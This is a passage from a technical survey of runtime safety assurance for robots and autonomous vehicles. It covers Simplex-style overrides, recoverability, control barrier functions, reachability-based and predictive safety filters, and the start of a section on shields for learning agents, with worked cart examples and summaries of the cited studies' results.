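All these methods require a backup controller that engineers can trust. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, drop that requirement. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, which are machines under software control.) In their design the backup controller proposes a complete plan at every step, and the decision module checks the plan before relying on it:

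1. The advanced controller proposes a single command.
2. The backup controller extends it into a plan that begins with that command and ends in a state that is safe indefinitely, such as standing still.
3. The decision module simulates the whole plan.
4. If the plan is safe to the end, the module stores it and carries out the first command. Otherwise it discards the plan and carries out the next command from the plan it already had.

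For the cart, the plan might be to hold 2 m/s for 0.1 s and then brake to a stop. It passes if the wall is at least 1.8 m away, the same limit as before.

The safety proof shows that the robot always has a safe plan to follow, because it starts with one and the module replaces a stored plan only with another that it has checked. A bug in either controller, or a calculation that takes too long, can't cause a collision as long as the checker and its model of the robot are correct. However, the proof would also hold for a module that rejected every new plan and never let the robot do its job. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove a result they call transparency. The advanced controller keeps control throughout if all its commands are recoverable and the backup and the checker find a safe plan whenever one exists.

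In a simulated test of the design, 12 robots started on a circle and each headed for the opposite side. Both controllers were made unreliable by cutting short the calculations they depend on. The module rejected the proposed plan 10 times, and every robot still reached its target. The smallest distance between any two robots was 1.724 units, above the required minimum of 1.7. In a run with seven robots, the backup controller itself proposed a plan in which two paths crossed, but the robots followed the stored plan and separated safely.

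The second study simulated groups of F-16 aircraft crossing a circle. The backup controller used neural networks that issue turning instructions to avoid collisions. Their designers intended them mainly for two aircraft at a time, and Mehmood and colleagues adapted them for larger groups.

| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
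| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

The module had to keep the aircraft 1,500 ft apart, and a separation below 500 ft counts as a near collision. With four aircraft, the networks alone were also safe, but they sent the aircraft on wide detours. Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft fly closer to their direct routes.

A margin of half a foot is reassuring only in a simulation, where aircraft move exactly as the checker predicts. When Mehmood and colleagues added uncertainty to the seven-robot case, the module had to compute reachable sets instead of running a single simulation. That took only about 2 ms, but those robots have very simple dynamics, and the F-16 model takes much more computation. A laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, so simulating 15 of them one after another would be less than four times faster than real time. Within the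 two-second decision period, the laptop could check a plan about seven seconds long, which is short for aircraft that need almost two minutes to cross the circle. More processors would help, since the aircraft's motions can be simulated in parallel.

### Choosing the moment to switch

The recoverable region sets the latest safe moment to switch, but an earlier switch may be smoother. Miller and colleagues (2024), cited in *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), use reinforcement learning to optimize the switching rule. Training could, for instance, reward the rule for every step that the advanced controller stays in control and penalize it heavily for every unsafe state. A rule trained this way will tend to switch late, and like other learned software it can be wrong in situations not covered in training. It is much safer to let the learned rule choose only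 among moments that pass a separate test of recoverability, because a poor choice can then make the robot's motion rougher but not unsafe.

Berrueta and colleagues use the same separation, but with an optimizer instead of a learned rule. Their software predicts when the robot will leave the recoverable region and picks an earlier time to switch. Any time before the predicted exit is safe, so the optimizer can look for the smoothest handover.

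Berrueta and colleagues also argue against a common way of proving safety. Many safety filters depend on *forward invariance*, the property that a robot which starts in the safe set never leaves it under its normal, filtered control. They object that proving this requires a model that is accurate throughout the safe set, including its edges. A racing car is fastest when its tyres are about to slide, which is when models are least reliable and data scarcest. They also object that a filter changes commands near the edge, so the robot performs worse even when its own plan would have turned out well. Some filters reduce the modelling problem by using a trusted backup, but they blend the two controllers' commands, so the robot follows neither the plan it was given nor the recovery that engineers tested.

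Their alternative is to prove something only about the recovery mode. They require it to be *contracting*, meaning that it brings nearby paths closer together at a guaranteed rate γ. If *L* is the distance between the robot and a reference path, measured in a suitable way, then after *t* seconds of recovery

*L*(*t*) ≤ *L*(0) × e^(−γ*t*)

The states within a distance *r* of the reference form a tube. At its edge, the recovery mode pulls the robot inwards at a rate of at least γ*r*, so no disturbance weaker than that can push it out. If the whole tube lies in the safe set, the robot can run any behaviour inside the tube, including an untested one, as long as it switches to the recovery mode before leaving.

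This moves the modelling problem to the recovery mode. A tube wide enough to be useful on a racetrack includes states in which the tyres have little grip left, and the recovery proof has to hold in those states too. Berrueta and colleagues accept that the guarantee is only as strong as that proof. The main reason to prefer their approach is that a conservative recovery is still easier to model than an aggressive lap.

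### The quadrotor and the racing car

Berrueta and colleagues compared three methods in 20 simulated flights of a four-rotor drone past an obstacle of uncertain size. The obstacle's half-width ranged from 0.66 to 0.80 m. The drone's fast plan assumed only 0.30 m, while its recovery mode assumed the full 0.80 m.

| Method | Safe arrivals | Mean time | Mean path length | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
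| Standard barrier filter | 0 of 20 | – | – | – |
| Barrier filter with backup | 20 of 20 | 6.72 s | 13.4 m | 0.23 m |
| Recoverability | 20 of 20 | 5.21 s | 12.3 m | 0.15 m |

The researchers set the standard filter to avoid a ball of radius 0.30 m, but every real obstacle was more than twice that size. With the correct size, the filter might have done as well as the others, so its result is not evidence against filters.

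The comparison with the second filter is fairer, because it had the same information and the same two modes. The recoverability method was 22.5% faster, but probably more because blending two controllers' commands slowed the drone under the other filter than because flying aggressively helped. The drone never left the tube, which allowed it to deviate by at most 8 cm from the recovery path, so it must have arrived at about the same time as it would have in recovery mode alone. The gusts were stronger than the proof allows for, so staying inside the tube is a good experimental result that the theory did not guarantee.

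The racing car gives better evidence that the method can run on a real machine. The researchers drove a full-size autonomous IndyNXT car for 30 minutes in the rain, at up to 20 m/s. The normal mode followed an aggressive line round the track and the recovery mode a conservative one. With *e* for the sideways distance from the conservative line in metres, and *w* for the rate at which it changes in metres per second, the tube was

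0.5*e*² + 1.5*w*² ≤ 1

A car that is 1 m off the line and drifting at 0.5 m/s scores 0.875 and is inside the tube, but at 0.6 m/s it scores 1.04 and is outside. The software evaluated this formula along a five-second prediction, about ten times a second.

The override made eight recoveries. In one, the software predicted that the car would cross the limit in 1.68 s and scheduled the switch at 0.75 s, leaving 0.93 s for a handover that takes about half a second. Across the eight recoveries, the median sum of the absolute values of *e* and *w* fell from 0.38 to 0.04. The researchers report no comparison run without the override, so we don't know how many of the eight would otherwise have ended off the track. The onboard software also replaced some of the theory's exact calculations with faster approximations.

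### Giving control back

Phan and colleagues note that in the original Simplex design, the advanced controller stayed off until a person re-enabled it. This makes sense when a bug in a new control program triggered the override, because the bug will still be there. But an exploring robot often triggers an override for a reason that soon passes, such as a person stepping into the aisle. If the backup can only brake, the robot then stands still until somebody restarts it.

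Berrueta and colleagues' proof also covers only a single switch to the recovery mode. Their car must have returned to the aggressive line between its eight recoveries, but they leave it to future work to develop a certified rule for switching back.

The obvious return rule, handing control back as soon as the override condition no longer holds, can cause chattering. Suppose a cart faces a pallet in an aisle. The advanced controller drives forward at 0.5 m/s, and the backup reverses at the same speed. The advanced controller can steer round the pallet only if it takes over at least 1.2 m away. The module checks every 0.1 s, in which time the cart moves 5 cm, and the cart changes direction in negligible time.

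With one shared threshold, the backup controller drives whenever the gap is below 1 m and the advanced controller drives otherwise. With two thresholds, the backup still takes over below 1 m but keeps control until the gap reaches 1.3 m.

| Time | One threshold: gap | In charge next | Two thresholds: gap | In charge next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 1.00 m | advanced | 1.00 m | advanced |
| 0.1 s | 0.95 m | backup | 0.95 m | backup |
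| 0.2 s | 1.00 m | advanced | 1.00 m | backup |
| 0.3 s | 0.95 m | backup | 1.05 m | backup |
| 0.4 s | 1.00 m | advanced | 1.10 m | backup |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 0.8 s | 1.00 m | advanced | 1.30 m | advanced |

With only one threshold, the cart changes direction ten times a second and never gets past the pallet. Adding a second threshold for returning control lets the advanced controller take over again at 0.8 s, with enough room to steer round the pallet. Engineers call the gap between the two thresholds *hysteresis*, and household thermostats also use it to avoid rapid switching.

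The fix works only because 1.3 m is more than the 1.2 m that the advanced controller needs. If the controller needed 1.5 m, the cart would roll forwards and backwards every 1.4 s, which is gentler on the motors but gets the cart no further. Designers must therefore consider the robot's task as well as its safety when choosing the return threshold.

Another remedy is a *minimum dwell time*, which keeps the backup in charge for a fixed period after each override. A dwell time of 0.5 s would let the cart reverse to 1.2 m, just far enough. The minimum must apply only to the backup, because keeping the advanced controller in charge for a minimum time could block an urgent override. A fixed period also does not adjust to what happens during it. If a person pushes the pallet towards the cart, the gap may be no larger after half a second than before.

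Phan and colleagues use two thresholds for a small simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At full speed, their module overrides the advanced controller if the nearest obstacle would be less than 0.41 m away after the next step. It returns control only at 0.81 m or more. The extra 0.4 m is the distance the rover covers in five steps at top speed, so the advanced controller is certain to keep control for at least four steps. For other machines, the module simulates the advanced controller for a number of steps and returns control only if no override would occur in that time. This rule can return control sooner because it takes account of what the advanced controller will do, but its prediction is only as accurate as the simulation.

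SOTER's return rule makes no prediction about the advanced controller. Desai and colleagues define a smaller set inside the safe region, which they call "safer", and require that:

- from any state in the safe region, the backup keeps the robot in that region
- from any state in the safe region, the backup eventually brings the robot into the safer set and holds it there for at least one decision period
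- from any state in the safer set, no command can take the robot out of the safe region within two decision periods

The advanced controller regains control when the robot enters the safer set, so the backup must be able to bring the robot there. Some backups that look adequate can't do this. If the cart is standing 10 cm from the wall, it is outside the safer set, because two periods of full acceleration would leave it unable to stop in time. A backup that can only brake would leave the cart there and the advanced controller would never regain control, so the cart needs a backup that can reverse.

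The third condition prevents an immediate switch back to the backup, but it guarantees the advanced controller only one decision period in control. If that period is 0.1 s, the robot could still switch several times a second. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a large safer set and a short decision period give the advanced controller more time in control but make frequent switching more likely. They leave the choice to the programmer.

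Jäger and colleagues found that an explicit hysteresis setting can be unnecessary. Their backup controller takes over at the edge of the large recoverable region and returns control only inside the much smaller ellipse at its centre, so the two boundaries are already far apart. In simulation, shrinking the return boundary by a further 10% or 20% made no consistent difference.

### Learning from an override

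If a controller regains control unchanged, it may repeat its mistake. In Neural Simplex, designed by Phan and colleagues, the advanced controller is a neural network that keeps learning while the backup controller is in charge. At each step, the network still proposes a command, and the system simulates what that command would have done. If the result would have been unrecoverable, the network receives a large penalty.

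In 10,000 simulated runs of the rover, the backup had to take over in 456, which provided about 71,000 of these training updates. The researchers then tested the network without any override from 1,000 starting positions. Retraining reduced the number of runs in which it proposed an unrecoverable command from 100 to 8, and increased the number in which it reached its target from 865 to 970. Continuing the original training for three million more samples helped less, presumably because few of those samples came from situations where the rover got into trouble. However, the obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the test provides little evidence of how the rover would do in a new building.

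The penalties proved essential in a separate test, in which Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance an upright pendulum. In one group, the override replaced each unrecoverable command and the network trained on the replacement, so it learned only from safe commands. These networks later proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs. A second group trained on its own unrecoverable commands, each with a penalty, and later proposed none. This training didn't require carrying out any dangerous commands, because the backup controller brought each run to a safe end. An override that keeps the robot's mistakes out of its training data can therefore leave the robot permanently dependent on the override.

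### Safe at every step, with the mission lost

A robot usually needs several overrides. Desai and colleagues divide the software of a surveillance drone into three parts, each with its own backup and switching rule. One part plans a route clear of obstacles, another keeps the drone close to that route, and the third lands the drone before the battery runs out. They prove that if each part meets its own conditions, and no two parts control the same output, the drone meets all three safety requirements. *SOTER on ROS* (2020), which brings the framework to a widely used set of robot software, argues that the monitor is extremely difficult to design when a single Simplex module covers the whole robot.

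None of these parts checks whether the drone will finish its work. Suppose a cart has enough charge to drive 400 m and is 150 m from its charger. The advanced controller sends it to explore an empty corridor that leads directly away from the charger. After 125 m, the cart has enough charge for 275 m and is 275 m from the charger. If it goes any further, it can't get back. The cart has hit nothing, so a collision monitor would detect no problem until the cart stopped with a flat battery. The cart passes the point of no return long before it fails, just as a cart approaching a wall does.

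*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) extends the recoverability test to such cases. Each mission has checkpoints to visit, a goal, zones to avoid and a fuel budget. Before the car carries out a command, a monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects the command if any predicted state breaks a driving-safety limit or makes the mission impossible to complete.

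They tested the new monitor in a driving simulator by injecting faulty commands that made the car skip a checkpoint, enter a forbidden zone or waste its fuel. The car drove 108 missions with each method. Without any override, it completed 44% of them. With a conventional Simplex override, which checked only driving safety, it also completed 44%, and the override detected none of the mission faults. With the new monitor, it completed 73%, and the monitor detected 59% of the faults. In a smaller test with a learned driving policy, the success rate was 28% for the policy alone, 25% with the conventional override and 75% with the new monitor.

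These results show clearly that a collision monitor can miss a failing mission. They are weaker evidence that the new monitor would handle real faults, because the researchers injected only the three kinds of fault that it checks for.

Predicting further ahead helped up to a point. With one-step prediction, the car completed 52% of its missions and the monitor intervened about 17 times per mission. With four steps, the car completed 72%, with about five interventions per mission. In missions without faults, the four-step monitor rejected 8% of good commands. That figure is uncertain because the success rates in this part of the study are all multiples of one sixth, so they may come from only six runs.

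The monitor intervened in all 30 missions it failed to save, and in 24 of them the car also broke a driving-safety limit. Detection was late or absent in only nine. The main weakness was the fallback action, which slowed the car and kept it in its lane. That is a sensible response to an imminent collision, but it does not take the car back to a missed checkpoint.

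## Safety filters that correct commands instead of taking over

A safety filter leaves the advanced controller in charge and corrects its commands. Many times a second, it solves a small optimization problem:

minimize ‖*u* − *u*₀‖², where *u* must keep the robot in *K*

Here *u*₀ is the intended command, *u* is the corrected one, and ‖*u* − *u*₀‖² is the squared difference between them. *K* is a region that contains no unsafe states and is *control invariant*, meaning that the right commands can keep the robot in it forever. The safe set usually can't serve as *K* because it includes unrecoverable states.

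The advantage over switching is clearest when a command has several parts. Suppose a robot that can move in any direction receives a command to approach a wall at 2 m/s while moving along it at 1 m/s, and the highest safe approach speed is 1 m/s. A backup controller that brakes would stop both movements, whereas a filter would slow the approach to 1 m/s and leave the movement along the wall unchanged.

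Finding *K* is the hard part. The three main methods differ in how much of the work engineers do in advance and how much the robot does while moving.

### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* *h* gives every state a number, which is zero or positive inside *K* and negative outside it. The filter permits a command *u* only if

*ḣ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −α*h*(*x*)

where *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes under that command and α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. Deep inside *K*, *h* is large and may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. If the condition always holds, then after *t* seconds *h* is at least *h*(0) × e^(−α*t*), which gets smaller but never reaches zero.

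In many robots the command has a linear effect on motion, so that doubling a force doubles its contribution to the acceleration. The problem then becomes

minimize ‖*u* − *u*₀‖², subject to ∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) ≥ −α*h*(*x*)

where *f* describes how the state changes without a command, *g* describes what the command adds, and ∇*h* describes how *h* varies with each state variable. This is a *quadratic program*, a problem with a squared quantity to minimize and linear constraints, and a robot's computer can solve it in real time.

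The hard part is finding *h*, which must be done before the filter can run. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial that also tests the main methods on simulated race cars, explains that no universal formula exists. A function is a valid barrier only if, in every state in *K*, the machine can carry out at least one command that satisfies the condition.

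### A barrier that ignores the brakes

Suppose the cart must stay 0.5 m from a wall, and the designer chooses *h* = *d* − 0.5, where *d* is the distance to the wall in metres. The designer treats the speed *v* as the command. Since *d* shrinks at the rate *v*, the condition becomes

*v* ≤ α(*d* − 0.5)

As the cart approaches, its speed limit falls. To keep to the limit, it has to brake at α*v*. With α = 1 per second, it may hold 2 m/s until it is 2.5 m from the wall and must then brake at 2 m/s², which is exactly what its brakes can do. (This calculation and those below leave out the cart's reaction time.)

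With α = 5, the filter still permits 2 m/s at 0.9 m from the wall. The cart would then have to brake at 10 m/s², five times harder than it can. Even at full braking it needs 1 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 0.6 m/s.

| α | Braking starts at | Braking rate required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 m | 2 m/s² | stays 0.5 m away |
| 2 | 1.5 m | 4 m/s² | stops 0.5 m away |
| 3 | 1.17 m | 6 m/s² | stops 0.17 m away |
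| 5 | 0.9 m | 10 m/s² | hits the wall |

At α = 2, the cart violates the barrier condition while braking but happens to stop in time. The design wrongly assumes that the cart can change speed instantly.

More elaborate barriers can fail for the same reason. A *high-order* barrier handles commands that affect position only through acceleration, but it still assumes the acceleration can be as large as needed. Wang and colleagues tested one on a simple five-state simulated car that had to stay on a race track. The car avoided a collision in only 68 of 100 runs. The barrier also did not account for the car's limits on speed and turning rate.

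The remedy for the cart is to subtract its braking distance, as in the barrier used for switching:

*h* = *d* − 0.5 − *v*²/(2*b*)

where *b* is the braking rate. The command is now the acceleration *a*, and the condition becomes

*a* ≤ *b*(α*h*/*v* − 1)

At the edge of *K*, where *h* = 0, this requires *a* ≤ −*b*, which is full braking. The filter therefore never requires more braking than the brakes can deliver, whatever the value of α. Now α only determines how early the cart starts to slow down. At 2 m/s, it starts 3.5 m from the wall with α = 1 and 1.9 m from the wall with α = 5.

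### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Few robots have a one-line formula for their braking distance. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes the equivalent for any machine with a known model. It starts from a margin *l*(*x*), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative if the robot has broken a rule. The *value function* is

*V*(*x*) = the maximum, over all possible sequences of commands, of the smallest future value of *l*

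*V* is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as safely as it can. The cart's safest action is to brake fully, which makes its smallest margin *d* − 0.5 − *v*²/(2*b*). The improved barrier is therefore the cart's value function. The states where *V* is zero or more form the largest possible *K*.

To compute *V*, the software lays a grid over all states and starts with *V* = *l* at every point. It then repeatedly replaces each value with the smaller of *l* at that point and the best *V* the robot can reach in one time step. It stops when the values no longer change. During operation, the robot looks up *V* and its slope, and the filter can use them in the quadratic program in place of *h*.

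The grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, the cart's two variables need 10,000 points, and six would need a trillion. Wang and colleagues used a coarser grid for their five-variable car and still needed about 159 million points. They put the practical limit at around six variables on standard hardware. A finer grid also requires shorter time steps, which adds more computation.

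For larger problems, researchers train a neural network to approximate *V*. The training penalizes the network wherever its output fails to satisfy the equation that defines *V*, so no grid is needed. Because the network only approximates *V*, it may rate an unsafe state as safe. Engineers therefore simulate the robot from many random states that the network rates as safe, and raise the threshold for "safe" until failures are rare enough. If 2,300 such runs all succeed, engineers can be almost certain that the failure rate for states drawn in the same way is below 1%, because a rate of 1% or more would produce 2,300 successes in a row less than once in ten billion times.

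Raising the threshold also rules out some safe states. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (Kim, Sharpless and colleagues, 2025) tested a network on keeping three simulated vehicles apart, a problem with nine state variables. In 0.8–2.2% of tests, depending on how aggressive the filter was, the network rated the starting state as safe but the vehicles still came too close. After the researchers raised the threshold, this never happened, but the network wrongly rejected the starting state in 7–16% of tests. The most aggressive setting needed the largest increase. A widely used type of neural barrier function, which does not solve the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, wrongly rated the starting state as safe in 28–31% of tests.

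### Predictive safety filters and backup barrier functions

A *predictive safety filter* doesn't compute *K* in advance. Instead, it looks for a way to stay safe from the current state, and repeats the search at every step:

1. Take the current state and the intended command.
2. Find the plans, usually covering the next second or two, that respect every limit and end in a state that is safe indefinitely, such as standing still.
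3. Choose the plan whose first command is closest to the intended one. (Some versions compare the whole path.)
4. Carry out the first command and start again.

The predictive filter resembles Black-Box Simplex in keeping a safe plan in reserve, but Black-Box Simplex can only accept or reject the intended command. Suppose the cart is 1.75 m from the wall, moving toward it at 2 m/s, and the advanced controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s². With 0.1 s steps, the cart can accelerate at up to 0.47 m/s² and still stop 0.5 m from the wall, so the filter commands 0.47 m/s² instead.

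Engineers need to prepare only a model and a set of safe final states. The robot does the remaining computation as it runs, using a search that is much slower than solving a quadratic program. In *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (Jun and Joa, 2026), the search took about 80 ms per step on a desktop processor, for a simulated car that needed a new command every 100 ms. But the filter can account for a new obstacle as soon as the sensors detect it. An exploring robot needs this ability, because a value function computed for an earlier map may be wrong for the current one.

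*Backup barrier functions* combine the two approaches. Engineers supply a backup controller and a small region in which it is certain to keep the robot safe. At each step, the software simulates the backup controller for a few seconds and checks whether the robot reaches that region safely. *K* consists of all the states from which it does, and the filter permits any command that keeps the robot in *K*. Because the backup controller obeys the robot's real limits, the filter never relies on more braking than the robot can produce. But the software must calculate how a change in the current command would shift every later point on the simulated path, which takes much more computation than an ordinary barrier function.

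Wang and colleagues tested a shortcut that replaces these many constraints with one smoothed constraint. The backup controller slowed the five-variable car almost to a standstill while steering it away from the track's edge. The resulting safe region was nearly correct, with 2.4% of states wrongly rated as safe, yet the filtered car avoided a collision in only 73 of 100 runs. The researchers suspect that the smoothing caused the failures.

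### When no command is permitted

Two valid barriers can conflict. Suppose the cart is driving towards a wall and a person is walking close behind it. The barrier for the wall limits the cart to 0.5 m/s, while the barrier for the person requires at least 0.8 m/s so that the person doesn't walk into the cart. No speed satisfies both, so the quadratic program has no solution.

The most thorough remedy is to combine the requirements before computing *K*. In Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the designer defines *l* as the smallest of all the margins. The value function then excludes states in which the cart could satisfy each requirement separately but not all of them at once, so the filter acts before the cart reaches such a state. This method requires a model of how the person will move, and every moving object adds state variables.

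A simpler remedy is to let the filter raise α when no command satisfies the original condition. This helps if the condition was stricter than necessary, as with the cart at α = 2, which could stop in time even though it violated the condition. It can't help the cart at α = 5, which no longer has enough room to stop.

A predictive filter can also fail to find a plan. Requiring each plan to end in a safe state guards against this, because the robot can then fall back on its previous plan, as in Black-Box Simplex. Jun and Joa leave this requirement out and note that their filter therefore can't guarantee a solution at the next step.

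### Errors in the model

All these filters rely on a model of the robot. Suppose the floor is wet and the cart can brake at only 1 m/s², while the improved barrier assumes 2 m/s². With α = 5, the filter first intervenes 1.9 m from the wall, but the cart needs 2 m to stop, so it hits the wall even if it brakes fully at once. With α = 1, the filter starts to slow the cart at 3.5 m, and it stops more than 0.5 m from the wall. A small α therefore gives some protection against model error, but it also slows the cart when the floor is dry.

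A *robust* filter accounts for the error by assuming the worst case within limits the designer sets, such as a braking rate between 1 and 2 m/s². The guarantee then holds for any error within those limits, but if they are very wide, the robot will hardly move. Other filters update their model with new data during operation.

A small fixed margin can be enough. Wang and colleagues measured what it costs with a more realistic model of a small race car, the F1Tenth, which has seven state variables and includes tyre slip. Their filter used a simpler, four-variable model, and a separate controller made the car follow the filtered motion as closely as it could. They counted how many gates along the track the car passed in a fixed time:

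| Setting | Runs without a collision | Gates passed |
|---|---|---|
| α = 2 | 98% | 125.5 |
| α = 1 | 100% | 120.8 |
| α = 2 with a small margin | 100% | 124.9 |

Lowering α reduced the distance by almost 4%, while the fixed margin reduced it by only 0.5%. The researchers could tune the margin by watching the simulated car crash, which is harder to do with a robot in an unfamiliar building.

### Safe but stuck

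Suppose the goal lies directly behind a wide wall. The advanced controller commands the robot to drive straight toward the goal. The filter removes the part of the command that would take the robot into the wall, which here is all of it, so the closest permitted command is to stand still. The robot is at an *unwanted equilibrium*, a point where the filter's correction cancels the command toward the goal.

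The shape of the obstacle matters. If the robot reaches a flat wall off to one side, it slides along the wall to the point opposite the goal and stops there. If it reaches a round pillar slightly off centre, the same filter lets it slide round the pillar and continue. (Several filtered robots can also block one another.)

A filter that looks ahead can get stuck too. Jun and Joa simulated a car in 100 parking scenarios with four possible parking goals. In half of them, a wall blocked the side that the learned policy initially preferred. With a predictive filter that followed only the policy's preferred path, the car stopped near the wall and never reached a goal in those 50 scenarios. It never reached a goal in them with a second filter either, which corrected all four candidate paths separately and chose the one with the best predicted score over the next two seconds.

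They fix this by giving the filter all four paths, with a probability for each. The filter looks for a safe path that is likely given all four, so it can switch to another goal when the wall makes the most likely one impractical. With a two-second horizon, it reached a goal in all 50 blocked scenarios and in 49 of the 50 open ones. The filter that followed only the most likely path reached a goal in all 50 open scenarios with a two-second horizon, but in none of them with a one-second horizon. None of the three filters allowed a collision, so a test that counted only collisions would not have shown any difference between them.

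The new filter can only choose among the paths the policy outputs. If all four lead into the same dead end, the robot needs a new route from its planner.

### Jerky corrections

The command that does most to increase *V* is usually an extreme one, such as full braking or full steering. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest way to use it, which is to leave the intended command alone until the robot reaches the edge of *K* and then apply the extreme command. If the advanced controller keeps pushing towards the edge, this causes chattering. A predictive filter can also be abrupt. In the example above, it let the cart accelerate at 0.47 m/s², and 0.1 s later the only safe plan left was to brake almost as hard as possible.

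Applying the barrier condition everywhere, with *V* in place of *h*, fixes this by making corrections begin early and grow gradually. A filter that acted only at the edge of *K* would let the cart drive at 2 m/s until it was 1.5 m from the wall and then brake fully. With the barrier condition and α = 5, gentle braking starts at 1.9 m. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement over whether filters cause or cure chattering, since filters that act only at the edge behave much like switches.

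The value function can itself cause sudden changes. When a car is heading for the middle of an obstacle, the best escape may change from left to right within a few centimetres, and *V* has a kink there. The quadratic program needs the slope of *V*, which has no single value at a kink. Kim and colleagues avoid this by using a network whose output is smooth everywhere, which introduces a small error near the kink.

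### Motion that the constraint doesn't cover

A filter can keep its constraint perfectly while another part of the machine runs out of control. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025) analyse this problem in *When are safety filters safe?* Their simplest example has three state variables:

*ẋ*₁ = *x*₂

*ẋ*₂ = *u*

*ẋ*₃ = 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃

Without a filter, an ordinary controller brings all three to the desired values. A filter is then added to keep *x*₁ from becoming negative. With the researchers' settings, it also stops *x*₁ from falling too fast, by requiring *x*₂ ≥ −2*x*₁. This means 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ can never be negative, so *x*₃ grows at a rate of at least *x*₃. Once *x*₃ is positive, it grows exponentially. The controller could bring it down only by making *x*₁ fall faster than the filter permits, so the system fails even though the filter keeps *x*₁ from becoming negative.

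If the last term of the third equation is −*x*₃ instead, *x*₃ settles by itself and the filter causes no such problem. In control theory, a system whose hidden part settles in this way is called *minimum phase*. Choi and colleagues extend the idea to filters by requiring that the controller be able to stabilize the hidden part using only the commands that the constraint permits. For linear systems with a single command, this is possible only if the hidden part is stable by itself. They conclude that the designer must not use the filter if this requirement isn't met.

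The second example is a cart that balances a pole. The constraint keeps the pole within 60° of upright. A standard filter achieves this, but the cart drifts steadily away and in a real room would eventually reach a wall. In this case the drift can be corrected, because some of the permitted forces also bring the cart back. A controller designed to choose those forces failed when the filter's constants, which play the role of α, were 2, because the pole responded too slowly. It worked when they were 10.

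A small α is better when brakes are limited or the model is uncertain, but the drifting cart needed a large one. The theory assumes that the motors can supply any force, so a real cart might have no value of α that meets both requirements.

### Filters on race cars

Racing is a demanding test because an overly cautious filter slows the car and an overly permissive one lets it crash. Wang and colleagues tested several filters on the F1Tenth model, with 100 runs for each filter or trained network. In the "local view" versions, the network receives the car's position relative to the track instead of its position on a map.

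| Filter | Runs without a collision | Gates passed |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier from a simplified model | 100% | 125 |
| Hamilton-Jacobi network, map position | 98.8% | 136 |
| Hamilton-Jacobi network, local view | 100% | 132 |
| Neural barrier, all versions | 100% | 151–159 |
| Hamilton-Jacobi network trained by reinforcement learning, local view | 100% | 94–147 |

The 98.8% is an average over several trained networks that had the same design and differed only in the random numbers used in training. One of them let the car crash in 6% of its runs, and the others never did. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of learning the value function for the whole track. The local-view version had an easier task and trained in two hours instead of ten.

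The comparison includes no unfiltered car, so it shows which filters were slower than others but not how much a filter slows the car. It also suggests that a larger *K* does not necessarily make a robot faster. The neural barriers passed the most gates, yet the researchers could certify their safety on only about 25% of the track, compared with 51% for the local-view Hamilton-Jacobi network. In the simpler five-variable test, the car passed 80 gates with the exact value function and 90 with a neural barrier, even though the barrier wrongly rejected many safe states. A filter with a large *K* lets the car get closer to the edge, where it may need stronger corrections. The researchers expect a better racing controller to benefit more from the extra room.

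In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026) tested a filter on a full-size electric car with a human driver. The driver raced around an oval track with 12 m turns while the filter corrected both steering and motor torque. The filter used a neural network that approximates the value function for an eight-variable model of the car. They trained the network mainly on paths that only just stay on the track, because those paths mark the edge of *K*. The filter took about 3 ms per step.

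The car stayed on the track throughout the experiment. The filter changed the steering angle by up to 0.6 radians, most of the car's range of 0.71, and cut the torque by more than 1,200 Nm before turns. It mostly left the driver's commands alone on the straights. In one turn the driver steered too little, and the car left the track in a simulation of the driver's unfiltered commands.

The car slowed from 13.5 m/s on the straights to 9.7 m/s at the turns. Most of this slowing would probably have been necessary even without the filter, because taking a turn with a 12 m radius at 13.5 m/s requires a sideways acceleration of about one and a half times gravity, which is more than ordinary tyres can provide. A barrier based only on the distance to the track's edge would have responded too late, because a car that enters a turn too fast may still be in the middle of the track. The paper gives no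 lap times without the filter and no success rate over repeated runs. In simulation, even the longest-trained networks had a failure rate of about 8%, so one successful session on a closed course is weak evidence that the filter would be reliable elsewhere.

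## Shields for robots that learn by exploring

Safety filters suit commands that can be adjusted by small amounts, such as a steering angle. Many learning robots instead choose from a short list of actions, such as "turn left" or "speed up", which a filter cannot adjust this way. Engineers protect these robots with shields, which remove unsafe actions from the list.

### Why trial and error conflicts with safety

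In reinforcement learning, a program called the *agent* improves its policy by trial and error to earn more reward. Each attempt at a task is called an *episode*. One common method, *Q-learning*, keeps a running estimate of how much reward will eventually follow from each action in each state. If the agent always chose the action with the highest estimate, it could settle on a poor policy, so it chooses some actions at random, perhaps 5% of them.

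An agent that learns by exploring finds out that an action is harmful by performing it. Designers can deduct reward for every crash, but the deduction has no effect until crashes have happened, and even then it may be too small to deter them. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated agent to visit checkpoints near a gravity well, with a large penalty for falling in. Checkpoint rewards came more often than the penalties and outweighed them, and after training, 99.2% of the agent's episodes were unsafe.

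### Building a shield step by step

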